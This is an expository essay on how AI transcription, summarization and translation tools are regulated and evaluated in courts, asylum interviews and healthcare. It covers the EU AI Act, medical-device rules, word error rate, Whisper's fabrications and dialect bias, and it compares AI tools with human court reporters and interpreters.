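The Brazilian approach usefully directs attention to the step where somebody could catch the error, but how well it works depends heavily on what "review" means in practice. Checking the transcript of a three-hour hearing against the recording takes at least three hours, which uses up much of the time the software saved. A reviewer who reads only the transcript will correct misspelled names and odd sentences but won't notice that the software left out a "not".

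### The AI Act's product route

Hospitals hardly appear in Annex III, apart from uses such as emergency triage. A medical tool is more likely to become high-risk through Article 6(1), which concerns products that EU safety law already regulates. The European Commission describes two conditions in its draft guidelines, and a system has to meet both:

1. The AI system is itself a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I of the Act, such as those on machinery, toys or medical devices, or it is a safety component of such a product.
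2. That law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent organization, usually a "notified body", examines the product or the manufacturer's quality system.

A safety component is a part that has a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The Commission's example is software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it counts as a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Failure includes incorrect outputs, and the danger must be more than theoretical.

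The provider of a component of a regulated product has to consider what happens if the software is wrong. Under the Annex III route, by contrast, a transcription tool can be exempt however often it invents words. The exemption for preparatory tasks applies only to uses listed in Annex III, so a company whose AI scribe meets both conditions of Article 6(1) can't avoid the high-risk tier by arguing that the doctor still makes the decision.

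But under the AI Act, whether a scribe is high-risk depends on medical-device law. The Commission says the Act "builds on the sectoral risk classification of regulated products", and the Act adds no separate assessment of how dangerous a medical product is. The Commission's draft chapter on Article 6(1) gives no example of a scribe.

### When an AI scribe is a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease; being used in a hospital does not by itself make it one. EU guidance excludes software that only stores, archives or transmits data or performs simple searches.

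The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in *Snitem*, a 2017 case under the previous law. It ruled that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even though it doesn't act directly on the patient's body. The court also accepted that one program can contain some modules that are devices and others that aren't. A scribe's transcription module would therefore not become a medical device merely because it shares a screen with a dose checker. By contrast, the Commission's draft rule on combined systems under Annex III can place a whole product in the high-risk tier.

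The device's class depends on Rule 11 of the Regulation, which puts software in class IIa or higher if it provides information that people use to make diagnostic or treatment decisions. If those decisions could cause serious harm, the class rises to IIb or III. Most other software is in class I. Manufacturers can generally assess class I software themselves, but software in class IIa or above needs assessment by a notified body, and that requirement triggers Article 6(1) of the AI Act.

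Three versions of a scribe show how this works:

- A scribe that only writes down what the doctor and patient said is probably not a medical device. It changes the form of the information and has no medical purpose of its own.
- A scribe that also suggests a diagnosis or a change of medication almost certainly is one. It would be in class IIa at least, and therefore high-risk under the AI Act.
- A scribe that condenses the consultation into a structured note is the difficult case. If the manufacturer presents the note purely as documentation, it has a reasonable argument that the product is not a device. If it advertises that the note highlights clinically relevant findings to guide treatment, that argument largely disappears.

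The difficulty with the documentation argument is that doctors use notes to treat people. A colleague who sees the patient next month will rely on the summary to learn which drugs the patient reacted to. The manufacturer can answer that doctors relied on handwritten and word-processed notes in the same way, and nobody certified word processors as medical devices. Unlike a word processor, however, a summarization tool determines which symptoms the note leaves out.

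British authorities have given a clearer answer on summarization. In April 2025, NHS England published guidance on AI scribes that reflects the position of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator. Under this guidance, a product that only produces a transcript that qualified staff can easily read and verify is unlikely to be a medical device. A product that also uses generative AI to process the transcript further, for example to summarize it, probably is one, although its intended purpose still matters.

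The reason has to do with interpretive choice. A doctor can check each line of a transcript against a conversation that has just ended. With a summary, the doctor also has to judge what the software selected. This selection matters under the British position, whereas the Commission's asylum example exempts both transcripts and "neutral" summaries.

A product can be a medical device without facing much scrutiny. NHS England has asked for at least class I status for products that summarize, and in Great Britain the manufacturer of a class I device can declare its own compliance and register with the MHRA. British rules still derive from an older EU directive without Rule 11, and the AI Act doesn't apply there. In the EU, by contrast, if a summary is a medical device because it informs treatment, Rule 11 seems to put it in class IIa for the same reason, and Article 6(1) of the AI Act then makes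 it high-risk. European manufacturers therefore have a strong incentive to describe their summaries as administrative documents.

### Translation in criminal proceedings

EU criminal procedure law sets a standard for the interpretation or translation itself and has no risk tiers. Directive 2010/64/EU gives suspects and defendants who don't understand the language of the proceedings a right to interpretation and to written translation of essential documents. Essential documents always include charges, judgments and decisions that deprive someone of liberty. The state pays for the interpretation and translation, whatever the verdict.

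The quality must be "sufficient to safeguard the fairness of the proceedings". In particular, defendants must know the case against them and be able to defend themselves. They can complain if the quality is too low for that. In a 2021 judgment the Court of Justice added that national courts must be able to review the quality of the interpretation, so appointing an interpreter is not enough.

The Directive predates neural machine translation and does not mention AI. It requires member states to try to set up registers of qualified translators and interpreters, which suggests that its drafters had humans in mind, but it does not expressly ban software. If a police force machine-translates an indictment, the Directive's test is therefore whether the translation is good enough for that defendant. The AI Act does not apply this test to the tool, so a tool outside Annex III can still produce a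 translation that violates the Directive.

The rules restrict summaries more tightly. Authorities may replace the written translation of an essential document with an oral translation or oral summary only as an exception, and only if this doesn't make the proceedings unfair. The drafters evidently thought a defendant can lose something important when someone else decides which parts of an indictment to pass on.

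A weakness of a quality standard is that defendants can complain only after they notice a problem, and someone who doesn't know the language will struggle to notice a fluent mistranslation. A high-risk tier would require testing before the tool reaches any defendant, but it would not give the individual defendant a remedy for one bad translation. The Directive protects only suspects and defendants, so a witness whose statement the police machine-translate has no rights under it, even though an error in the translation may harm the defendant.

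### The classifications compared

| Task | Rule | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation that directly informs a US federal decision | M-25-21 | Presumed high-impact if it is a principal basis for the decision | The agency acts on the translated text |
| Transcription or summarization for a US federal agency | M-25-21 | Not listed, but can be high-impact | The general definition still applies |
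| Machine translation of critical health texts | Section 1557 regulation | No tier; a qualified human translator must review it | The importance or difficulty of the text |
| Transcription for a judge in Brazil | Resolution 615/2025 | Low-risk | A responsible person does the final review |
| Document summaries in Brazilian courts | Resolution 615/2025 | Low-risk | Support work under human supervision |
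| Plain transcript of a consultation | EU medical-device law | Probably not a device | No medical purpose of its own |
| Summary intended to guide treatment | EU medical-device law and Article 6(1) | Probably class IIa, and so high-risk | It informs medical decisions and needs a notified body |
| Plain transcript of a consultation | NHS England and MHRA position | Unlikely to be a device | Staff can easily verify it |
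| AI-generated summary of a consultation | NHS England and MHRA position | Probably a device, at least class I | The software processes the content further |
| Translation of charges and judgments | Directive 2010/64/EU | No tier; the quality must be sufficient | The defendant's right to a fair trial |

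## Transcription: choices, errors and how to measure them

A transcriber has to decide many things that the sound leaves open, although most words in a clear recording are simply right or wrong in the transcript. The standard accuracy score also penalizes a trivial slip as much as one that reverses somebody's testimony. Transcription is therefore harder to classify than it looks beside translation and summarization. Even so, NHS England is less concerned about a plain transcript than about a summary because staff can check it, and the European Commission calls court transcription largely clerical.

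### What a transcriber has to decide

Speech has no punctuation or capital letters, and people often speak in unfinished sentences, so anyone transcribing it has to decide what to do with pauses and false starts, where to punctuate, how to spell dialect, who is speaking and how to treat unclear words.

*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives five defensible transcripts of one sentence full of false starts, spoken by someone with aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a stroke or other brain injury. The fullest version keeps every "um", half-word and repetition, and the shortest reads "He wanted to, they were having a ball". All six people with aphasia who stated a preference wanted the shortest, because it was closest to what the speaker meant. A speech therapist might want the fullest. Which version a user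 gets depends on the software's defaults. When Mei and colleagues ran their tests, Amazon's service kept filler words and half-words that most of its rivals dropped.

The choice can matter a lot in an asylum interview. If the applicant says "he had a gun, no, a radio", a clean transcript may contain only "he had a radio". The omission might protect the applicant from being unfairly suspected of changing the story, or it might hide a real change, and the caseworker can't tell which.

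Punctuation can also change the facts in a transcript. Without punctuation, the invented applicant's statement reads "I did not see who took my brother that night the neighbour said he had a police radio". A full stop after "night" means the brother was taken that night, while one after "brother" means the neighbour spoke that night.

Dialect is a harder problem because converting it to standard English can change the meaning. *Testifying While Black*, a blog post by Jones and Kalbfeld about their research on court reporters, describes an American appeal that depended on the sentence "he finna shoot me". The judge thought the tense was unclear without "is" or "was". But in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, speakers can drop "is" but not "was", so the sentence can only mean that he is about to shoot. Standard English requires a verb there, and a transcriber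 who adds "was" moves the threat into the past.

The transcriber must also assign each line to a speaker. "So you knew him" is a question if the caseworker said it and an admission if the applicant did. Where the sound is poor, the transcriber can mark a gap or write down a best guess.

### How far a transcript is an analysis

Linguists have long argued that choices like these make every transcript an interpretation. In 1979, Elinor Ochs, who studied how small children talk, called transcription "a selective process reflecting theoretical goals and definitions". Davidson (2009) reviewed three decades of writing on the subject in *Transcription* and treated the claim as unrefuted. Ochs thought researchers should leave out whatever their research question doesn't need, because a transcript with everything in it is nearly unreadable.

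*The politics of transcription* (Bucholtz, 2000) argues that "All transcripts take sides." Its main example is the interrogation of a burglary suspect in a 1995 California case. The suspect offered to confess in return for a kiss from his fiancée, who was also in custody. In the police transcript, the officer says "I'll do that for you", then something unintelligible. Bucholtz, working from a poor copy of the tape, heard the suspect ask "Promise?" and the officer reply "Not before we talk". Elsewhere, the police transcript has the officer saying "I'm not going to make you deal with anybody", which sounds protective, but Bucholtz heard "I'm not going to make a deal with anybody", which sounds like bargaining. The defence gave the court a revised transcript and argued that the officer had coerced the confession. It lost, and the suspect received a life sentence under the state's "three strikes"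 law.

Bucholtz admits that her own version isn't neutral either. The only person who checked it was the public defender, who badly wanted to agree with it. But she still supports it with evidence. The police transcript gives the line "See you got to understand" to the suspect, and she gives it to the officer because he uses the same phrase again moments later. A better copy of the tape might have settled who spoke. Interpreting the tape means judging weak evidence, but one version can still be more correct than another.

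So the argument applies only partly to a plain court record. If the microphones are good and people speak one at a time, whether a witness said "not" doesn't depend on anyone's theory. The transcriber still chooses how to punctuate and whether to include hesitations, but these choices are usually harmless. The argument is stronger when speech is faint, overlapping or in a dialect the transcriber doesn't know well. Even clear speech can be treated unequally. Bucholtz cites research by Anne Walker showing that court reporters corrected the grammar of judges and lawyers but not that of ordinary witnesses.

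### Word error rate

The standard measure of transcription accuracy is word error rate. A tester compares the software's transcript with a reference transcript that a careful human has made, and counts the fewest changes that would turn one into the other:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference. Character error rate applies the same formula to letters and spaces. The table shows scores for four possible transcripts of the ten-word sentence "I did not see who took my brother that night".

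| Transcript | Word error rate | Character error rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| I did see who took my brother that night | 10% | 9% | Reverses the testimony |
| I did not see who took my brother night | 10% | 11% | Reads oddly, but the meaning survives |
| I didn't see who took my brother that night | 20% | 5% | None |
| I did not see who took my brother that night he had a gun | 40% | 30% | Adds a weapon |

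Dropping "not" and dropping "that" each count as one error, although only the first changes the meaning in a way that matters. The missing "not" is also harder to notice, because "I did see who took my brother" is grammatical, while "my brother night" is obviously broken. Writing "didn't" for "did not" is harmless but counts as two errors, unless the tester treats the two forms as equal before counting.

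Testers do make such adjustments, which affect the results. They nearly always remove punctuation, so moving the full stop in the applicant's account would not count as an error. Mei and colleagues found that the treatment of false starts could change which product performed better. On the speech of people with aphasia, OpenAI's Whisper beat Amazon's service when they cleaned the transcripts lightly but lost to it when they cleaned them thoroughly.

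The rate is also an average over a whole recording. At 5%, a 12,000-word interview has about 600 word errors, and the rate doesn't show whether any of them is a missing "not". The four invented words about a gun would add only 0.03 percentage points to the rate.

### Measures that weigh meaning

Researchers have proposed several replacements. One of the earlier ones, which *SMART* (2026) cites, is semantic distance. A language model converts the reference and the transcript into lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance between them is

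$$d = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is close to zero when the lists point in the same direction. This rightly forgives "didn't" for "did not". It is less dependable on negation, because a sentence and its opposite share a topic and almost all their words, so their lists can be very similar.

A more direct method is to ask a language model whether the transcript preserves the meaning. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) describes two measures, LATTEScore and S²ER, that give a yes-or-no verdict. The model should fail the transcript that lost "not" and pass the one that lost "that". The verdict can depend on which text the model reads first, so testers swap the order and repeat the question. *WAXAL* (2026), a collection of speech in African languages, scores a transcript 1 if the meaning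 survives, 0.5 if part of it does and 0 if it is lost. The model's scores matched those of native speakers well, but the check covered only 99 examples in two of the 19 languages.

*AgenticASR* (2026) describes another measure, which compares the answers a language model gives from the reference with those it gives from the transcript. This would detect the lost "not" if the model were asked "Did the applicant see who took the brother?", but not if it were asked only about the date.

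How a transcript should be judged depends on its purpose. *AgenticASR* introduces a benchmark that rewards readable text that keeps the speaker's final intent. A transcript scores better if it resolves self-corrections, so that "a gun, no, a radio" becomes "a radio". This is sensible for dictating an email, but it is a bad idea for a police interview because it removes what the speaker first said.

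Readers' preferences are a doubtful guide for the same reason. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026) found that word error rate was not the best predictor of which transcripts people prefer, and recommends character error rate with a meaning-based measure as a second check. The second check is essential. In the table, character error rate penalizes the reversal less than the harmless slip because *nadidam* and *didam* differ by only one letter in Dari script.

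All of these measures need a reference transcript. A buyer can use them to choose a product, but not to find errors in a new interview that doesn't have one.

### Fabrications

Word error rate is especially poor at showing fabrications, which researchers usually call hallucinations. If nobody speaks, the reference transcript has no words, so $N$ is zero and the rate is undefined.

The best-known evidence concerns Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 13,140 short segments of American interviews, nearly 40 hours of audio from 437 people with and without aphasia. The researchers ran each segment twice, in April and May 2023, and looked for places where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said. In one segment the speaker talked about bread and peanut butter. The first run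 added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

The researchers confirmed by hand that 187 segments, or 1.4%, contained fabrications. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses any fabrication that appears identically in both runs. They classified 38% of the fabricated transcripts as harmful: 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained invented names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% contained phrases such as "Thank you for watching!", with some overlap. They assessed only the content and did not study whether any transcript affected a decision. An invented illness might mislead judges, while a stray "Thank you for watching!" would probably mislead few of them.

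Pauses seem to be a large part of the cause. Whisper fabricated text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from people without it. On average, 41% of the recording time for people with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for the others. Once Koenecke and colleagues allowed for pauses, the separate effect of aphasia was no longer statistically clear, although Mei and colleagues found one in their larger follow-up. Koenecke and colleagues expect similar problems for very old people and non-native speakers. Asylum interviews might also be difficult, because there are silences while the applicant thinks or somebody takes notes.

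When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced fabrications, probably because of an update by OpenAI. The follow-up by Mei and colleagues found fabrications in at least 0.9% of segments, and 53 of the 56 confirmed cases involved speakers with aphasia. The two results don't conflict, because Mei and colleagues collected their transcripts in October 2023, before that update.

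Koenecke and colleagues ran the same 187 segments through five rival companies' services, found no fabrications, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The test was a little unfair to Whisper, because they had chosen segments on which it had failed. Newer systems also fabricate text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several on recordings of pure noise, for which the correct output is no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and FunASR did so for 29.3%.

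Hallucination rates on audio without speech are much higher than the 1.4% for interviews, and they vary with the sounds in the test. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański et al., 2025), according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov et al., 2026) reports 86.88% for the same model on a different set. Adjusting the model's internal signals cut this to 27.33%, with little loss of accuracy on real speech. A buyer can't assume that a product includes such a fix. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that Whisper is still widely used and that developers train other recognizers on its output, which can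 pass on its defects.

### Dialect, accent and audio quality

An average error rate can also hide large differences between speakers. An earlier study led by Koenecke, published in 2020, tested five commercial systems on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, which pointed to pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar as the main cause.

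Those systems are now obsolete, but the gap probably remains. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Metzger and colleagues of 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. That study found that the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking.

Mojarad and Tang tested five models on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. The error rate for the whole utterance rose when a speaker dropped "is" or "are", as in "she happy". Shortening a cluster of consonants, as in "tes'" for "test", mostly caused errors in that word. The two effects added up without making each other worse. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors from each feature did not consistently shrink.

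Some of those extra errors may be harmless. If a speaker says "she happy" and the software writes "she is happy", the score counts an inserted word even though the meaning is intact. But "he is finna shoot me" and "he was finna shoot me" would also get equal scores, although they differ in tense.

The choice of product can matter more than the speaker's accent. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared four services on speakers from the American Pacific Northwest. The average error rates were 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama Nation and 23% for Mexican American speakers. But Amazon's error rate for its worst group, 13%, was lower than any rival's rate for its best group. IBM's error rate was 21% for both white and African American speakers.

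These numbers call for some caution because Scott and colleagues tested the services in 2022, with only four speakers per group, and used single words in a fixed phrase. A recognizer given "write caught today" has no context to rule out "cot", so ordinary conversation might give quite different rates.

Speech disorders produce larger gaps. Mei and colleagues tested six services and found average error rates of 7% for people without aphasia, 13% for those with fluent aphasia and 21% for those who struggle to produce words. Across all groups, ten percentage points more silence in a recording was associated with about 2.3 points more word error. Background noise had a much smaller effect, but the recordings were of planned research interviews, presumably far quieter than a police car.

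Most of this evidence is about English. For other languages, more data may not be enough. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which training on equal amounts of each dialect still gave unequal results. An asylum office that buys a tool for Dari would need test results for Dari, preferably from recordings of its own interviews.

### How accurate people are

Human transcribers, the obvious alternative, also make serious mistakes. American court reporters need certification at 95% or 98% accuracy, but the test doesn't measure how well they transcribe non-standard dialects. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested working court reporters in Philadelphia on African American English.

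The 27 participants were a third of the city's official court reporters. They heard recordings of nine native speakers reading sentences such as "where my baby pacifier at?" Each sentence played twice, and the reporters then had ten seconds to write it down. They said the sound was better than they were used to in court. On average they got 82.9% of the words right. San Quentin News' *Inaccuracy of court records deprives people of constitutional rights* gives the range as 58.4% to 91.2%, so even the best reporter fell short of 95%.

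Only 59.5% of the sentences were completely correct. If errors fell at random, an 82.9% chance of getting each word right would give

$$0.829^6 \approx 0.32$$

for a six-word sentence, so only about a third of such sentences would be correct. The errors evidently bunched together, leaving many sentences perfect and others badly wrong. In 31% of sentences they changed who did something, or what, when or where it happened. One reporter turned "He a delivery man" into "he's Larry, man".

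The reporters also had to paraphrase each sentence, which is not part of their job. They paraphrased 33% of them correctly, or 23% according to another figure in the blog post. Some wrote down every word of a sentence correctly and still misunderstood it. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones.

This result isn't directly comparable with the software's, because the researchers chose sentences full of dialect grammar and played them without context, while a trial has context and plenty of ordinary sentences. But it undermines the idea that certified humans produce a nearly perfect record and that machines make it worse.

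People listening to poor recordings, such as covert police tapes, are also prone to what phoneticians call priming. Once someone suggests what an unclear recording contains, listeners tend to hear those words and struggle to hear anything else. The detective who makes the transcript often already has a theory of the case, and a jury that reads the transcript while listening may hear the detective's version. The public defender who checked Bucholtz's transcript had the same problem, but with the defense's theory of the case.

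Software has an advantage here because an ordinary speech recognizer has no information about the suspect, but users can remove that advantage by supplying some. Whisper, for example, accepts a prompt with expected names and terms. If an investigator enters the suspect's name, Whisper is more likely to transcribe a faint, similar-sounding name as the suspect's.

### Whether machine errors differ in kind

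Human transcribers also make errors that read fluently, and a reader can't tell from the transcript whether a person or a machine dropped a "not". One Philadelphia court reporter transcribed "he don't be in that neighborhood" as "We going to be in this neighborhood", which is readable but means nearly the opposite.

Koenecke and colleagues give "orchestra violence" as an example of a sound-alike error, which most readers will recognize as "orchestra violins". Readers can't correct a fabrication this way, because the speaker said nothing that resembles it.

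*Calm-Whisper* (2025), which proposes a fix for fabrications during silence, argues that reviewers can recognize and remove most fabrications during speech. Many of these are absurd, but some include plausible claims. In one transcript that Mei and colleagues quote, the fabricated words "I didn't take any medication, I took Hyperactivated Antibiotics" are attributed to a speaker who had described a viral illness. A reviewer would query the antibiotics, but the claim about not taking medication is entirely believable.

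People can also show doubt by writing "unintelligible" or asking the speaker to repeat something, although Jones and Kalbfeld say that courts strongly discourage reporters from interrupting in practice. Software often writes a sentence instead. This depends partly on how the software is designed. The model in *Whisper-Aware LLM*, trained to recognize uncertain sound, produced text for only 4.5% of the noise files.

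An office can look for fabrications by running a recording twice, as Koenecke and colleagues did, because invented sentences often change between runs. This won't work for the cough in the asylum interview, because a recognizer that scores *didam* slightly higher than *nadidam* will probably output *didam* both times. Running the recording through a second product might work better, if its developers didn't train it on the first one's output.

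That leaves human review, but priming is a problem there too. A reviewer who reads "I saw who took my brother" before playing the recording already expects to hear *didam* when the cough comes. Listening before reading would avoid this, but then the software would save the office little time.

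## Translation: choices, errors and how to measure them

Even with a perfect transcript of the asylum interview, a translator would have to add details that the applicant never gave, because Dari and English grammar require speakers to specify different things. Translation software also makes outright errors, and testers can classify each one by type and severity. But an error's severity often depends on facts about the case that the tester doesn't know.

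### What the source leaves open

A translator has to choose "he" or "she" when translating from Dari, and also has to choose a level of formality when translating into it. The caseworker's "you" becomes either the polite *shoma* or the familiar *tu*, and *tu* can make an official sound contemptuous.

Dari and English words for relatives don't match either. Dari speakers call a father's brother *kaka* and a mother's brother *mama*, while English uses "uncle" for both. Dari speakers also call unrelated older men *kaka* out of respect. If a translator writes "my uncle" for a friendly shopkeeper, the applicant seems to have left a relative out of the family details on the application form.

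Current software makes this kind of mistake. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 texts, images and recordings that most leading translation models mistranslate. In one text, a Korean shopkeeper calls an elderly customer "grandmother", which is ordinary politeness, but most models write "Grandma", as if the two were related.

Verbs can be even harder to translate. The Turkish suffix *-muş* can show that the speaker did not witness an event, and a translator into English needs an extra word such as "apparently" to keep this meaning. Without that word, hearsay reads as eyewitness testimony. Mandarin verbs have no tense, so the same sentence can mean "the police come every week" or "the police came every week", but only the first suggests that the speaker is still in danger.

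A fluent guess at an idiom can be worse than a literal translation. In Catalan, calling someone "a melon yet to be opened" means they are an unknown quantity. In a test by Zouhar and colleagues, one speech model translated this description of a new employee as "a bad egg". An English reader has no reason to question that translation, though they would have questioned a literal one.

Legal terms may have no counterpart in another language. Clément-Wilz, de Laforcade and Cennamo (2025), in *Translation in the European Union*, note that a language's legal concepts are shaped by the legal system that uses it. For example, an Afghan couple can conclude the *nikah*, the Islamic marriage contract, months before the wedding party. "Married" and "engaged" are both defensible translations for that period, but they imply different marriage dates. It is safest to keep the word *nikah* and explain it.

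Translation software sometimes gets a person's gender wrong even when the source text makes it clear. When Zouhar and colleagues asked for a Czech translation of "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record," Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine word for the nurses. This is an error rather than an interpretive choice, because only men can hold the men's record.

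### How a pronoun becomes a contradiction

In the invented applicant's sentence "The neighbour said he had a police radio", "he" translates the Dari pronoun *u*, which can mean "he" or "she". Suppose the neighbour is a policeman's widow who kept her husband's radio and heard about the raid over it. The applicant means that *she* had the radio, but the software writes "he", and the caseworker naturally takes "he" to be the man who took the brother.

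At a second interview, the applicant says that the neighbour is a widow and that she had her husband's police radio. The word "widow" makes the gender clear, so this time the software translates the sentence correctly. The caseworker now has one statement in which the abductor carried a police radio and another in which the neighbour had it. The applicant told the same story both times, but appears to have changed their account of whether the police were involved, which may decide the claim.

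The European Commission's draft guidelines would probably exempt the software that created this contradiction, but not a product that flagged it as a credibility concern.

The software writes "he" because that is the more likely word. Suppose 90% of the people with police radios in its training texts are men. If it always picks the more likely word and has no other clue, it writes "he" every time rather than nine times out of ten. It is then right 90% of the time but wrong about every woman.

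A careful translator could write "he or she", or add a note that the Dari doesn't specify. An interpreter in the room could ask who had the radio. Software that translates a recording afterwards can't ask the applicant, but it could flag the word for the caseworker.

Models rarely notice such problems unprompted. Each example in the collection by Zouhar and colleagues comes with rules that describe the mistake to avoid, such as using a feminine word for the nurses. In one experiment, models passed 7% of the examples on average, 13% when they first wrote their own rules, and 90% when given the human-written rules. Some of those rules practically contain the answer, so the 90% figure overstates the models' ability. It still suggests that an asylum office could largely solve the pronoun problem by telling the software to flag every Dari pronoun of unclear gender, though this approach only works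 for problems that someone has thought of.

The news site Rest of World reported in 2023 that an American court had rejected a Pashto-speaking woman's asylum claim because her written statement didn't match her interviews. In the interviews she said that she had gone through one event alone, but an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we" in the statement. The report relies on the account of the translator who found the error, and the error predates today's language models.

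### The interpreter as a conduit

Courts have often assumed that an interpreter passes on a speaker's words without affecting them. Under the "language conduit" doctrine in American evidence law, a court can treat the interpreter's English as the speaker's own statement. In *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), a federal appeals court listed factors to consider before applying the doctrine, including who supplied the interpreter, how skilled the interpreter was and whether they had a motive to distort.

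Research on working interpreters does not support the conduit view. For *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990), Susan Berk-Seligson recorded Spanish interpreters in American courts and found that they often changed how polite or hesitant a witness sounded. She then played mock jurors two English versions of the same testimony, with identical facts. The jurors found the witness more convincing and trustworthy when the interpreter had included polite forms such as "sir".

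Interpreters change lawyers' questions too. In *The Discourse of Court Interpreting* (2004), Sandra Hale found that Spanish interpreters in Australian courts regularly left out words such as "well" and "now". Lawyers use these seemingly empty words to make a question sound like a challenge. Claudia Angelelli surveyed interpreters in courts, hospitals and conferences for *Revisiting the Interpreter's Role* (2004), and found that they generally saw themselves as active participants in the conversation. Her survey is weaker evidence than the recordings, since people can be wrong about what they do at work.

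Professional codes limit some of these choices. The standards for interpreters in US federal courts require them to preserve the speaker's level of language without adding, omitting or explaining anything, so an interpreter who follows them won't soften an insult or advise the witness. But a ban on additions does not help with *u*, because both "he" and "she" add a gender that *u* does not specify, and a ban on explanations makes *nikah* harder to translate. The interpreter can ask for clarification or correct an earlier mistake, which puts the problem on the record. The conduit view therefore describes an interpreter's duty to be impartial better than it describes what interpreting involves.

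The same view makes software look better than it is. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, report that some people asked them for "translation" rather than "interpretation" because they wanted to know word for word what the other person said. The researchers think this belief in word-for-word translation leads people to regard machine translation as more objective than a human interpreter. Software does have the advantage of having no sympathy for the applicant or the police. But it still has to choose between "he" and "she", and its output normally doesn't show that it made a choice.

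### Scoring errors by type and severity

Professional testers don't usually compare a translation word by word with a reference, because two good translations can share few words. In one common method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a translator marks each faulty passage and gives it a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Testers then add up penalty points. With the common weights of 1 and 5, the calculation is

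$$\text{penalty} = 1 \times \text{minor errors} + 5 \times \text{major errors}$$

In a simpler method, Error Span Annotation, the translator marks minor and major errors and then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100.

The instructions in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) treat unnatural style, grammar or word choice as minor. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a study of Buddhist texts in the ancient language Pali, counts an error as major if it reverses a statement from negative to positive or says that the wrong person did something. Here are two possible translations of the applicant's statement, leaving the pronoun aside:

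| Translation | Minor | Major | Penalty | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I did not saw who has took my brother in that night. Neighbour told he was having police radio. | 7 | 0 | 7 | Clumsy, but the account survives |
| I saw who took my brother that night. The neighbour said he had a police radio. | 0 | 1 | 5 | Reverses the testimony |

The second translation gets the better score even though it could sink the claim. A heavier weight for major errors would fix this pair, but not the problem of averaging. Suppose a tester divides an interview into 100 passages and scores 99 of them at 95 and the one with the lost "not" at 20. The average is

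$$\frac{99 \times 95 + 20}{100} = 94.25$$

which is less than a point below the score of an interview without the error. The share of interviews with at least one major error would be more useful to an asylum office.

Severity also depends on what the reader does with the text. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), another study of Pali translation, labels defensible variation separately and classes an error as major if it would materially mislead a reader. Choosing "he" for *u* could be what *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls over-translation, adding detail that the source doesn't justify. A tester who sees only that sentence would probably mark the error as minor or not mark it at all, because recognizing it as major requires knowing about the widow.

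Annotators disagree about translation quality even on ordinary texts. In a 2025 round of an annual competition between translation systems, the correlation between different annotators' scores was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). A researcher who rechecked the Serbian results found that annotators had marked correct passages as errors and failed to flag nonexistent words.

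People score translations very differently once they know what to look for. Zouhar and colleagues asked 22 people fluent in both languages to score translations of 317 difficult examples. The raters first gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 77 and the human translations 81. After they read the rules for each example, Gemini's average fell to 68 and the average for the human translations rose to 91.

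AI judges did worse. All six models that scored the translations without the rules rated Gemini above the humans, with averages between 72 and 95. When the same models checked the translations against the rules, Gemini passed about 40% of the examples. Contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten machine translations failed it, so that pass rate is not an estimate of everyday quality. The human translators also had an advantage because they wrote the rules. But the scores show that a tester can rate a translation highly while missing the one problem that matters.

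### Where machines match professionals

On many ordinary texts, machine translation is now as good as professional work. Kocmi and colleagues had people evaluate translations in 16 language pairs in 2025, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled or beat the human translation in ten of them. From English into Russian, it scored 83 and the human translation 71. Human translators still did better in some pairs, such as Icelandic, where they scored 88, ten points ahead of the best system. Google has released stronger models since then, so machine translation probably compares better with human work now.

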